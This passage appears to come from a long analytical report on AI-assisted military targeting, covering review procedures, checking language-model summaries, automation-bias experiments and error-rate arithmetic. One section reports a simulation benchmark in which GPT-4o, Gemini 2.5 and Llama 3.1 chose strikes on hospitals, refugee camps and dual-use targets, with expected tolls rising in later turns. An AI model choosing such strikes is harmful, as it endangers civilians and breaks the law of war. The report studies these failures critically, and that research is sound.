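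The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the method assumes weapons work as designed and does not count people who happen to be walking or driving past. It also excludes secondary explosions, a serious omission if the warehouse is full of rockets. The estimate can also be wrong if the building's function has been misidentified. The instruction tells specialists to count civilians inside buildings with both military and civilian uses, so if the file describes the warehouse as purely military, the night watchman would probably not be counted.

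The estimate also determines who must approve the strike. Under the 2015 instruction, a strike needed approval at a higher level if expected casualties exceeded a set number, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed this value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended such a number because it forced commanders to discuss what civilian harm they would accept. Dorsey objects that such numbers can replace the judgement they are meant to inform, and makes the same objection to AI tools. Both concerns seem reasonable, but neither helps establish whether the building is a rocket store.

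A legal adviser reads the file and recommends whether the target is valid and what restrictions should apply, such as attacking only at night. This review catches correctly identified targets that the force may not lawfully attack, or may attack only with restrictions. It is less useful against factual errors, because a lawyer who reads that a building stores rockets will give advice on that basis.

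A designated authority, usually a senior operations officer, then validates the target for planning. The target needs a second validation before a strike, because circumstances and restrictions change. The Joint Chiefs of Staff send the most sensitive cases to the defense secretary or the president. The approving officer can see the agencies' votes, the lawyer's recommendation and the harm estimate, and should hear the assumptions behind that estimate. The officer can catch a missing step, an unresolved disagreement or a strike that does not serve the commander's aim.

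But a general who reads the same folder as a captain has no better way of knowing that the flour merchant has moved in. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners in 2015 could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target in Syria. He was complaining about missed opportunities, but the delay also affects accuracy, because the evidence is that much older when approval arrives unless someone looks again.

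Urgent strikes are checked less thoroughly. If intelligence confirms that the enemy is using a protected site and the strike cannot wait, the force may attack before anyone updates the lists. Some weapons that crews aim directly, such as tank guns and aircraft cannon, also do not require a formal harm estimate, although the law of war still applies. In these cases, most of the protection comes from the crew's final check of the target.

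### Checking what a language model wrote

A paragraph from a large language model is harder to check than a yellow box around a truck in an image, because the analyst has to look elsewhere for the evidence. Human Rights Watch warns in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that AI can produce false or misleading information, and that the person using it may see no sign that an inference is unreliable. A model can also leave out something important even when every sentence it writes is true.

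Analysts need different checks for invented claims and for omissions. Suppose a model summarises 40 reports about the warehouse and cites ten of them. If the summary includes a claim that trucks arrive every third night, the analyst can open the cited report and see whether it describes that pattern. But if one of the 30 uncited reports mentions a bakery's delivery contract that could explain the trucks, the analyst has to read or search those reports to find it.

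This uses up part of the time saved. If each report takes six minutes to read, all 40 take four hours. Reading the ten cited reports takes one hour, and reading ten of the other 30 at random takes another. The analyst still saves half the time, but has only a one-in-three chance of finding the bakery contract. Reading all 40 would remove the risk of missing it but save no time. These figures are invented, but any staff that uses summaries faces the same choice.

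A sensible compromise is to match the amount of checking to how the summary will be used. For a routine briefing, checking the citations may be enough. For a target folder, someone should read every report that bears on the building's function or on civilians nearby, and search specifically for evidence against the nomination. Using a second model to review the summary could catch some invented claims, but it cannot detect omissions if it receives only the summary.

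The shared-database problem can also affect legal review. Air Force Times reports that the language model in Maven drafts legal justifications for strikes. If a draft relies on a faulty summary, the legal and intelligence sections of the folder will agree, and the folder will look better supported than it is. A lawyer who wants an independent view has to go back to the intelligence reports, or at least ask an analyst who has read them.

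### A test of models' own choices

A language model that drafts courses of action can also recommend an unlawful attack even when it has the facts right. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) presents a benchmark for this kind of error and tests three general-purpose models on it: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

Each simulation had six fictional countries in an air conflict, all played by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to military strikes. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, set in equal numbers in the South China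 Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, for a total of 90.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The differences in dual-use strikes were not statistically significant. For the average number of civilian strikes, only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant.

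Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected death toll based on three historical attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average expected toll of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A model that behaves acceptably early in a simulated crisis may therefore do worse later, which a single test question would not reveal.

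The results are worrying but easy to overstate. Six countries each making three choices a turn for 14 turns gives up to 252 choices per simulation, and even Llama's civilian strikes were at most a percent or two of that total. Half the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. There was no human comparison group. The models had no special military training, and no officer reviewed their choices. All three models are now well behind the leading ones, so the results don't measure how current models behave.

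It does help to show which review would catch which mistake. The menu labelled a hospital as a hospital, so better sensors or a more current database would not have stopped the models from choosing it. A legal adviser would immediately spot a proposal to bomb a refugee camp. The models proposed strikes on dual-use targets, such as railway stations, far more often, and these are harder to judge because the same kind of strike may be lawful in one case and excessive in another.

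### Lavender and the Israeli reply

Israel's wartime practice has raised the question of how much checking human review actually involves. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) describes how Israel "banks" targets before a conflict, using AI-enabled databases that track and update thousands of them. A *Washington Post* investigation, summarised by Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that Israeli forces in Gaza used AI tools to generate more targets after exhausting their prewar list.

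In April 2024, Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. He wrote that officers spent only seconds reviewing each name before approving it for attack, although the Israeli army knew that the system wrongly marked some people. Human Rights Watch lists Lavender among systems that draw inferences from data to classify people or objects. It also studied four Israeli digital tools used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

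The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final decision on targets and that their decisions comply with the law of armed conflict. This addresses the charge that a machine chose whom to kill, but not the more specific charge about the quality of the review. An analyst can make the final decision in a few seconds, so both accounts could be true.

The length of a review matters especially when the target is a person. An analyst may recognise a launcher in a photograph, but a photograph of someone's face doesn't show whether they belong to an armed group. Membership has to be inferred from calls, contacts, movements or other records, which may be wrong or have an innocent explanation. An analyst could confirm in a few seconds that a file exists and perhaps compare a name, but reading the underlying intelligence would take much longer. If the review was as short as the magazine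 reported, it could have caught obvious mix-ups but very few mistaken inferences.

Records of what the analysts opened and how long they spent on it would make the dispute easier to settle; a rule requiring a human to approve each name cannot settle it. The records would need to cover the steps before final approval too, because a short review would be less troubling if another analyst had already examined the evidence for each person independently.

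### The last step in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone makers say software helps find or follow a target, but every company that spoke to the publication behind the Air Force Times report said it always leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of one of these companies, Aero Center, said this was to protect civilians.

These weapons are semi-autonomous, so the comparison with a headquarters reviewing target folders is imperfect. The operator has a recent view of the target and could spot the bakery vans at the warehouse door, which no search of an old database would show. But the operator would have little chance of noticing that a building's recorded function was wrong if its outside looked the same. An operator who receives coordinates for a former barracks and sees a plain building there may have no reason to stop the strike.

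There is also a practical reason to keep the operator. Matviyuk said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. The companies' statements describe how they design their products, not how carefully each crew looks before striking, and they are not a permanent commitment to keeping an operator. Matviyuk supports using people "less and less" in the drone operator's job, and considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives against targets that are not camouflaged.

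## How well people catch a machine's errors

A human reviewer protects the people near a target only if they notice when the software is wrong. Automation bias can lead reviewers to accept a wrong output, and algorithm aversion can lead them to reject a right one. Experiments have found signs of both, and a few have found that the machine made no difference. Much of the disagreement between studies seems to depend on how easily participants could check the answer themselves.

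### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The cadets took the test in May 2025. The public group came from a 2022 survey, from which the researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, judging by the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to look and part of the aircraft hidden. They answered first, and in most rounds then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and decided at random whether the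 advice would be right. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

| | West Point cadets | Public group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
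| Switched to a wrong AI answer when the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as the study counted it | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures are the most useful because they leave out rounds in which the AI was right. They also allow for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain it, but acknowledge they cannot prove this.

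Another possible explanation is that many people in the public group were guessing. Their practice scores suggest this is likely, since guessing would give 50 percent on a question with two answers. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser, and the statistical adjustment may not fully correct for that. The cadets also took the test three years after the public group, after ChatGPT had made AI errors familiar.

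The aversion figure is probably much too high. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, about the number expected if it included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. A cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as averse. About half the advice was right, so 229 cases of aversion would mean cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe of people who did so well in practice. The study is therefore poor evidence about aversion, though it remains decent evidence about automation bias.

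It also tested only one kind of automation bias. Participants always had an aircraft in front of them, so nobody could miss one because the software had failed to flag it, as an analyst might miss a truck that the software didn't mark.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had earlier reported the full survey of 9,000 adults from which the public group came. They expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. Among people with the least AI background, 20 percent changed their answer after AI advice. The share peaked at 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. These figures include changes to both right and wrong answers, so they show how often people changed their answers after AI advice but not how well they caught its errors. The top of the scale also included few real experts, as only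 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

### Tests with military personnel

The largest military experiment, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested a close copy of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, run with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. In that account, participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

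This shows which source people preferred but not how many errors they caught, because a reviewer who approves fewer strikes on a machine's advice will stop some correct ones as well as some mistaken ones. The result is hard to reconcile with the report that Israeli officers spent only seconds on each name from Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think that report was probably wrong. People may also be more careful when they know researchers will read their answers.

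*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment with 81 trainee officers in Australia. They watched film clips of an unknown person approaching friendly troops, aimed a simulated remote weapon with a mouse and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those from computer vision, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often participants made the right decision. Participants had room to improve, since in one set of clips they did much worse when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle. With only 81 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

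In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 active-duty personnel who stayed awake for about 24 hours. The participants searched sonar images of the seabed for threats in four sessions of up to three hours. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets, but it missed some and circled some harmless objects. As participants tired, their accuracy with the software held steady, but their confidence ratings became a worse guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. In real missions, the navy uses such ratings to decide what to send to investigate an object. The experiment doesn't establish that the software kept accuracy up, because nobody did the task without it while tired.

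In the first experiment of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, they changed their answer 58 percent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72 percent of trials, but accuracy fell to 54 percent, little better than guessing, when the robot disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not model real target identification.

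Dobos and colleagues suspect that the Australians ignored the labels partly because the briefing had warned that labels could be wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because Holbrook's participants also heard from the robot that it was fallible and followed it anyway. A more likely reason is that the Australians could still see the rifle or the camera, while Holbrook's participants could not look at the symbol again, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. If this explanation is right, an analyst with the drone footage open is much better placed to catch an error than a commander who reads "rocket store" in a target folder.

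### Why reviewers miss errors

Sometimes the reviewer never sees the evidence that would expose the mistake. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this a "triage trap". The software filters out competing explanations and presents a single best target, so the commander has nothing to compare it with. In the warehouse example, the software might have filtered out the possibility that the trucks belong to a bakery. This is an argument about how such systems could fail, and the article doesn't test one.

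People may not check the evidence properly even when it is on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors using AI, which are relevant because reading a scan resembles reading surveillance images. In one, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without it to 39 percent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but unlike the West Point test, it could measure how often people missed what the AI had missed.

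People may also miss errors because a long run of correct outputs has led them to trust the system. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists received ten correct suggestions, to establish the system's credibility, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 percent and 46 percent. The experiment cannot show how much the early run mattered, because it had no group that skipped the ten correct cases. But Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Improving the software may therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

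Visible mistakes have the opposite effect. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an aid after it made errors on easy targets, even though it was perfect on difficult ones. An analyst who sees a vision model label an obvious cement mixer as a launcher could stop trusting it in the cases where the analyst most needs help.

A busy analyst may accept a machine's label to save time, but may also ignore its alerts, because dismissing false alarms takes work. Smith and colleagues describe a "cry wolf" effect, in which people in a simulated drone task complied less with alerts when many were false. Their own experiment varied how long people had been awake, not how many cases they had to handle.

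The evidence on time pressure is suggestive at best. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the poorer view may explain the extra changes as much as the shorter deadline does. It is also reasonable to ask for help when the aircraft's tail is hidden.

Loss of skill is a slower problem. Sánchez reports a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. They found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28.4 percent of procedures in the three months before, and in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without AI in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, it appeared within three months, in experienced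 doctors. An analyst who rarely searches unmarked video might likewise get worse at it, and would then be less able to notice what the software missed or to work without it when a network fails.

### Which remedies have measured effects

Experiments have measured how warnings and explanations affect people's use of AI advice. The evidence for training is less direct, and none of the experiments described here tested adding a second human reviewer or deliberately inserting errors as a remedy.

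The West Point result suggests that training may help, but people were not randomly assigned to receive it. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half then received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the other half. The course did not fully protect the doctors from the effect of these errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

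Telling people how reliable a system is can also change what they do. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public group barely responded to the description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. The cadets' response was reasonable given what they knew, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so relying on it could not make them more accurate. The cadets would presumably also have trusted the Air Force's experimental targeting model, despite its badly inflated confidence score. Displaying a system's uncertainty helps only if someone has checked the figure against real results.

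A plain warning may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's systematic errors. The researchers first told participants what percentage of the AI's results were wrong, then tested whether a simpler message would work. An analyst who gets only a general warning must still work out which labels are wrong.

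The effect of explanations is harder to judge because they can make people accept more advice without making them better at spotting bad advice. In the Israeli experiment, Shereshevsky reports, more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and AI advice. According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations. But if the gap closed because people approved more of the AI's strikes, that helped only where the AI was right. A controlled study from the National Intelligence University (2023) did measure accuracy and found that experienced professionals did better with AI that explained more of its reasoning. People who considered themselves experts still engaged with it grudgingly.

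In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography*, participants saw the AI's verdict and a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points for students). Sánchez warns that heatmaps and similar explanations only approximate how a model reached its answer, and can be persuasive even when the answer is wrong. In a target folder, the most useful explanation is probably a plain list of facts an analyst can check: the date of the image, the location of the truck and a link to the intercepted call.

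How well a second reviewer catches errors depends a lot on what that person sees first. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled doctors to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A second analyst who opens a folder already marked "confirmed" may therefore follow the first analyst, just as the first followed the machine. Having the second analyst judge the image before seeing the machine's answer or the first analyst's would be safer, though it takes nearly as much labour as doing the work twice.

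Inserting errors deliberately is a good way to measure how well reviewers catch them. The radiology experiments did this, and Smith and colleagues placed artificial targets in sonar data from practice missions. A headquarters could add a folder to the analysts' queue that describes a known flour store as a rocket store, then record who approves it. Knowing that such tests occur might also keep people alert, but that would need separate testing. The headquarters would also need a very reliable way to remove the false folder before it reached a strike list.

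### When rejecting the machine is the mistake

People make serious errors without AI, and distrusting a good system can be deadly. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The Patriot missile accidents of 2003 are the usual example of trusting a system too much. Horowitz and Kahn describe how errors in the system's automated tracking and identification, together with a habit of relying on its automatic settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

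The best evidence that people can do better with AI than without it comes from medicine. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two human readers. It also cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI, so the reduced workload does not seem to have led to more missed cases.

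People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In another trial in the same review, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent on difficult written cases, compared with 74 percent for doctors who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. Newer models are far stronger, so doctors could miss out on more if they still cannot tell when to accept the advice.

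The radiography figures also support the optimists' view. Correct advice raised participants' accuracy nearly three times as much as wrong advice lowered it. If those effects stayed the same, the AI would lower overall accuracy only once it was wrong almost three times as often as it was right.

But overall accuracy is a poor measure for targeting, because missing a launcher and bombing a flour store have very different consequences. And algorithm aversion is a fault only when the machine is better than the person at the task. In the Pentagon figures from 2024, human analysts recognised objects correctly far more often than Maven did, so an analyst who overruled it would usually have had good reason. Armed forces have published very little that would let outsiders judge when the machine is better.

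### From a survey to a headquarters

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. Each question had two possible answers, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. About half the advice was wrong, which no armed force would knowingly tolerate in a working system. Analysts in a headquarters might use the same software for months and see errors much less often, which would probably make them less alert than the cadets. But they also know that people may die, and they can ask a colleague or open another intelligence report. Some of these differences probably make errors harder to catch and others make it easier, so there is no good reason to expect either the cadets' 8 percent or Holbrook's 58 percent to hold in a targeting cell.

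Surveys of attitudes are even further from the real task. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. The survey does not show whether the same officers would notice an error, such as an out-of-date photograph, at the end of a night shift.

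The sonar experiment comes closest to ordinary military work. Its participants had formal training in the task, used a realistic interface and worked for hours. But the software's error rates are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how hard its mistakes were to catch.

All of these experiments also tested people one at a time, whereas a targeting cell is a team with a commander. A junior analyst who suspects that the trucks are bakery vans has to say so while a colonel waits for the target list. War on the Rocks argues that doctrine and the tone commanders set determine whether officers treat judgement as a duty or as a delay. Kahn and colleagues make the related point that if staff follow procedures that place more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, mistakes will follow even if no individual is biased.

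A better test would have whole teams use their normal software during a long exercise to work through target folders, a known number of which are wrong. Scarlet Dragon would suit this test because exercise organisers already know what each practice target is.

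## How error rates and review time limit checking

An exercise with a known number of wrong target folders would show how often the software is wrong, how often reviewers miss its errors and how long they need. Outsiders can work out how these three figures depend on one another without knowing their values. The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative unless a source is named.

### Why most alerts can be false

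Suppose a vision model scans 10,000 vehicles and buildings around a town, and 200 of them (2 percent) are military. The model finds 90 percent of these, giving 180 correct alerts and 20 misses. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,800 civilian objects, giving 490 false alerts. Only 27 percent of the 670 alerts are correct.

Civilian objects outnumber military ones by 49 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces a lot of false alerts. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) sets out the general formula, an application of Bayes' rule, for people flagged by a surveillance system. It works equally well for trucks:

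share of alerts that are right = (s × π) ÷ (s × π + q × (1 − π))

Here π is the base rate, the share of all objects that really are military. The system flags a share s of the military objects and mistakenly flags a share q of the civilian ones. In the example, this gives 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), or 0.27.

The base rate can matter more than the quality of the software. This table keeps the same 90 percent and 5 percent and changes only the place (all figures illustrative):

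| Share of 10,000 objects that are military | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (a city far from the fighting) | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 2% (the town) | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 20% (an area full of troops) | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

An army that tests its software on a range full of tanks could therefore be badly surprised in a city.

People tend to overlook the base rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of breast screening, in which a test finds 80 percent of cancers and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy women. If 1 percent of the women have cancer, about 7 percent of those who test positive once have it. Doctors often put that figure at 80 percent. An officer who hears that a model "finds 90 percent of launchers" could make the same mistake and conclude that a truck it flags is 90 percent likely to be a launcher.

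The software can save time even when most of its alerts are false. At a minute per object, reviewing all 10,000 would take 167 hours, while reviewing the 670 alerts takes 11. Most false alerts are probably easy to dismiss. But if the analyst catches 80 percent of the false alerts and keeps all the correct ones, the analyst still passes on 98 civilian objects along with 180 military ones, so 35 percent of the nominations are wrong. A further check that is just as good and fails for unrelated reasons would cut this to about 10 percent, and another such check would cut it to about 2 percent.

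### Errors that pass review

The number of wrong nominations that get through a review is:

errors that pass = nominations × share wrong × share of the wrong ones that reviewers miss

If 5 percent of 1,000 target nominations are wrong and reviewers miss 20 percent of the wrong ones, ten wrong nominations pass. If reviewers miss roughly 8 percent, the rate Kahn and colleagues measured among West Point cadets, about four pass, though a targeting cell may do better or worse than the cadets.

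A second, independent check of the same quality would leave two of the ten errors, but a check that misses the same kinds of error as the first may leave all ten. If five of the ten come from a database entry that both reviewers rely on, the second check leaves those five and one of the others, so six errors remain.

The share of target nominations that are wrong before review can also be higher than the error rate at any single stage. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and considers how checks could reduce false positives at each stage. If each stage independently went wrong in 2 percent of cases, nearly 6 percent of nominations would contain an error.

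Better software may reduce the errors that pass by less than the formula suggests, because reviewers may become less alert as errors become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling data missed more of what they were looking for when it was rare. Suppose better software cuts the share of wrong nominations from 5 percent to 1 percent of 1,000, and reviewers who now seldom see an error miss half of them. The software makes one-fifth as many errors, but the number that pass only halves, from ten to five.

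Adding reviewers doesn't always help either. In one condition of the labelling experiments, what people were looking for appeared in 10 percent of cases. Individuals missed it more than half the time, and combining more people's judgements did not reduce the misses. A majority vote has this weakness whenever most voters are wrong. The calculation for a second check instead assumes that a single objection stops a nomination. This rule is safer for civilians but also stops more correct nominations. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of the 950 correct ones, one reviewer stops 95 and two independent reviewers stop about 180, some of which may be for trucks about to fire rockets.

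### Minutes per nomination

Twenty people who each spend a 12-hour shift only on review have 14,400 minutes a day between them. That allows 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 nominations, or 2.9 minutes for each of 5,000. The figures of 20 people and 5,000 targets are similar to those in the best-known claims about Maven, but nobody has shown that one cell of 20 reviews 5,000 targets a day.

If each report takes six minutes to read, a reviewer with 14.4 minutes per nomination can read two of the reports behind it, while one with 2.9 minutes can't finish any. Giving every nomination an hour of review would take 83 people for 1,000 nominations and 417 for 5,000.

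Unless the headquarters adds staff, a second check has to fit into the same total hours. If two people each review all 1,000 nominations, each has 7.2 minutes per nomination. If the shorter time doubles the share of errors each reviewer misses, from 20 to 40 percent, two independent checks leave eight of the 50 errors, only two fewer than one unhurried check. Splitting the time is worthwhile only if the reviewers don't miss many more errors when rushed, or if the second looks at evidence the first didn't have.

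Real workloads are probably less extreme on most days. At the early average of about 340 targets a day in the war with Iran, the same 20 people would have 42 minutes for each target. But staffs also review nominations that never lead to a strike, and the first day's total was roughly three times the average. Planners can also review fixed sites before a war, and other headquarters and agencies share the work. The time a cell spends on the day is therefore only part of the total checking time, and may be a small part for an old target.

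Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) asks whether operators can exercise independent judgement if they have to validate hundreds of recommendations in compressed time. The arithmetic can't settle this, because it doesn't show how long a good review takes. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the military would have to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target before anyone could judge whether faster decisions are adequately vetted. The number of sources matters as much as the time, because fifteen minutes comparing a recent photograph with the file could be more useful than an hour rereading the file.

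### What remains of the labour saving

Review time also reduces the labour that AI saves:

net saving = old labour − (machine handling + review + rework)

Suppose a staff used to spend two hours on each of 1,000 nominations, or 2,000 hours. With the software, the staff spends 100 hours preparing data and running the system, and another 250 hours reviewing each nomination for 15 minutes. Reviewers catch 40 of the 50 wrong nominations, and redoing those takes three hours each, or 120 hours. The new total is 470 hours, so the staff saves more than three-quarters of its labour.

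If a proper review takes an hour, the staff still saves a worthwhile 780 hours, or 39 percent. The saving nearly disappears if the commander uses the faster process to handle 5,000 nominations. Even at 15 minutes per review, the staff then works 1,950 hours, almost as many as before. It processes five times as many targets, but 50 errors get through instead of ten.

Breaking Defense reported that in one of the Air Force's planning trials, AI produced plans roughly 400 times faster than people, who took a little over five minutes a plan. If checking each AI plan takes two minutes, that advantage falls to less than threefold, assuming human plans need no checking.

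### Checking only some nominations

A headquarters that can't review everything properly has to choose what to review. It could check a random sample, or focus on the cases that look most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if they were.

A random sample is useful for estimating the error rate but poor at catching individual errors. If 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and the staff thoroughly checks 100 at random, it should find about five of the errors and leave about 45 unexamined. The estimate is rough, since five errors in 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 11 percent. Even a sample of 100 with no errors would be consistent with a rate of 3 percent, or 30 wrong nominations. If only one of the 1,000 nominations is a school, the sample has a 10 percent chance of including it.

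Analysts also can't learn what the software failed to flag by sampling its nominations. In the town, the 9,330 unflagged objects include 20 military ones, so an analyst would have to look at nearly 500 of them, on average, to find one. This is tedious, but it is the only way to learn how much the software misses. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, recommends making machine detection the default and requiring analysts to justify any manual scanning. That would save a lot of labour, but a headquarters that adopted it should exempt a regular random sample from the rule so that it can still measure what the software misses.

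Civilian agencies face the same choice about how to use limited review time. In SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, states audit a random sample of cases each month by re-interviewing recipients and collecting new information. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's error rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates two ways to catch errors before payment. In one, reviewers search for mistakes in the cases with the highest statistical risk. In the other, a language model compares the documents in each file and flags specific discrepancies. In the simulation, using the risk ranking alone cost about seven times as much as combining it with AI flags.

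The result depends on assumptions about an AI tool whose performance at this task is largely unproven, though the advantage remained when Chohlas-Wood varied those assumptions. Reviewers in the simulation spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80 percent of the real errors they review. Searching one part of a case without a flag takes ten minutes and works half the time. The simulation assumes that 80 percent of flags are genuine, so each corrected error takes about eight minutes of review. If only 27 percent were genuine, like the alerts in the town, each correction would take 23 minutes.

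More importantly for targeting, Chohlas-Wood assumes that AI can't detect income from a job the applicant never disclosed, because nothing in the file mentions it. For the same reason, AI would miss a flour merchant who moved into the warehouse after the last report. Reviewers in the combined method also check only the flags in a flagged case. In a headquarters, somebody could correct a flagged coordinate and send the folder on still listing the wrong function for the target.

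The value of reviewing only high-risk nominations depends on how well the staff can identify them and how busy the staff is. With 1,000 nominations, the 20 reviewers could spend all their time on the riskiest 200, at 72 minutes each. Suppose they then miss only 10 percent of the errors in those nominations. A quick review of all 1,000 lets ten of the 50 errors through. To do better, the selective review would need at least 45 of the errors to be in the riskiest 200, and few risk rankings are likely to be that accurate.

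With 5,000 nominations, concentrating on the riskiest cases looks better than reviewing them all. If reviewers spend 2.9 minutes on each nomination and miss 60 percent of the 250 errors, 150 pass. If they instead spend 14.4 minutes on each of the riskiest 1,000 and miss 20 percent of the errors there, fewer pass overall, provided those 1,000 contain more than half the errors. An overloaded staff may therefore be right to skip the low-risk cases, although it will still let through far more errors than a staff with fewer nominations.

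The software's own confidence scores are a poor basis for the ranking unless someone has tested them. The Air Force's experimental targeting model was overconfident, so a review reserved for doubtful cases would have missed most of its errors. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well in perfect conditions and then failed after a subtle change. Pierson writes that doctrine for handling confidence scores is limited, and that none of it is clear on how machine error carries through into analysts' reports.

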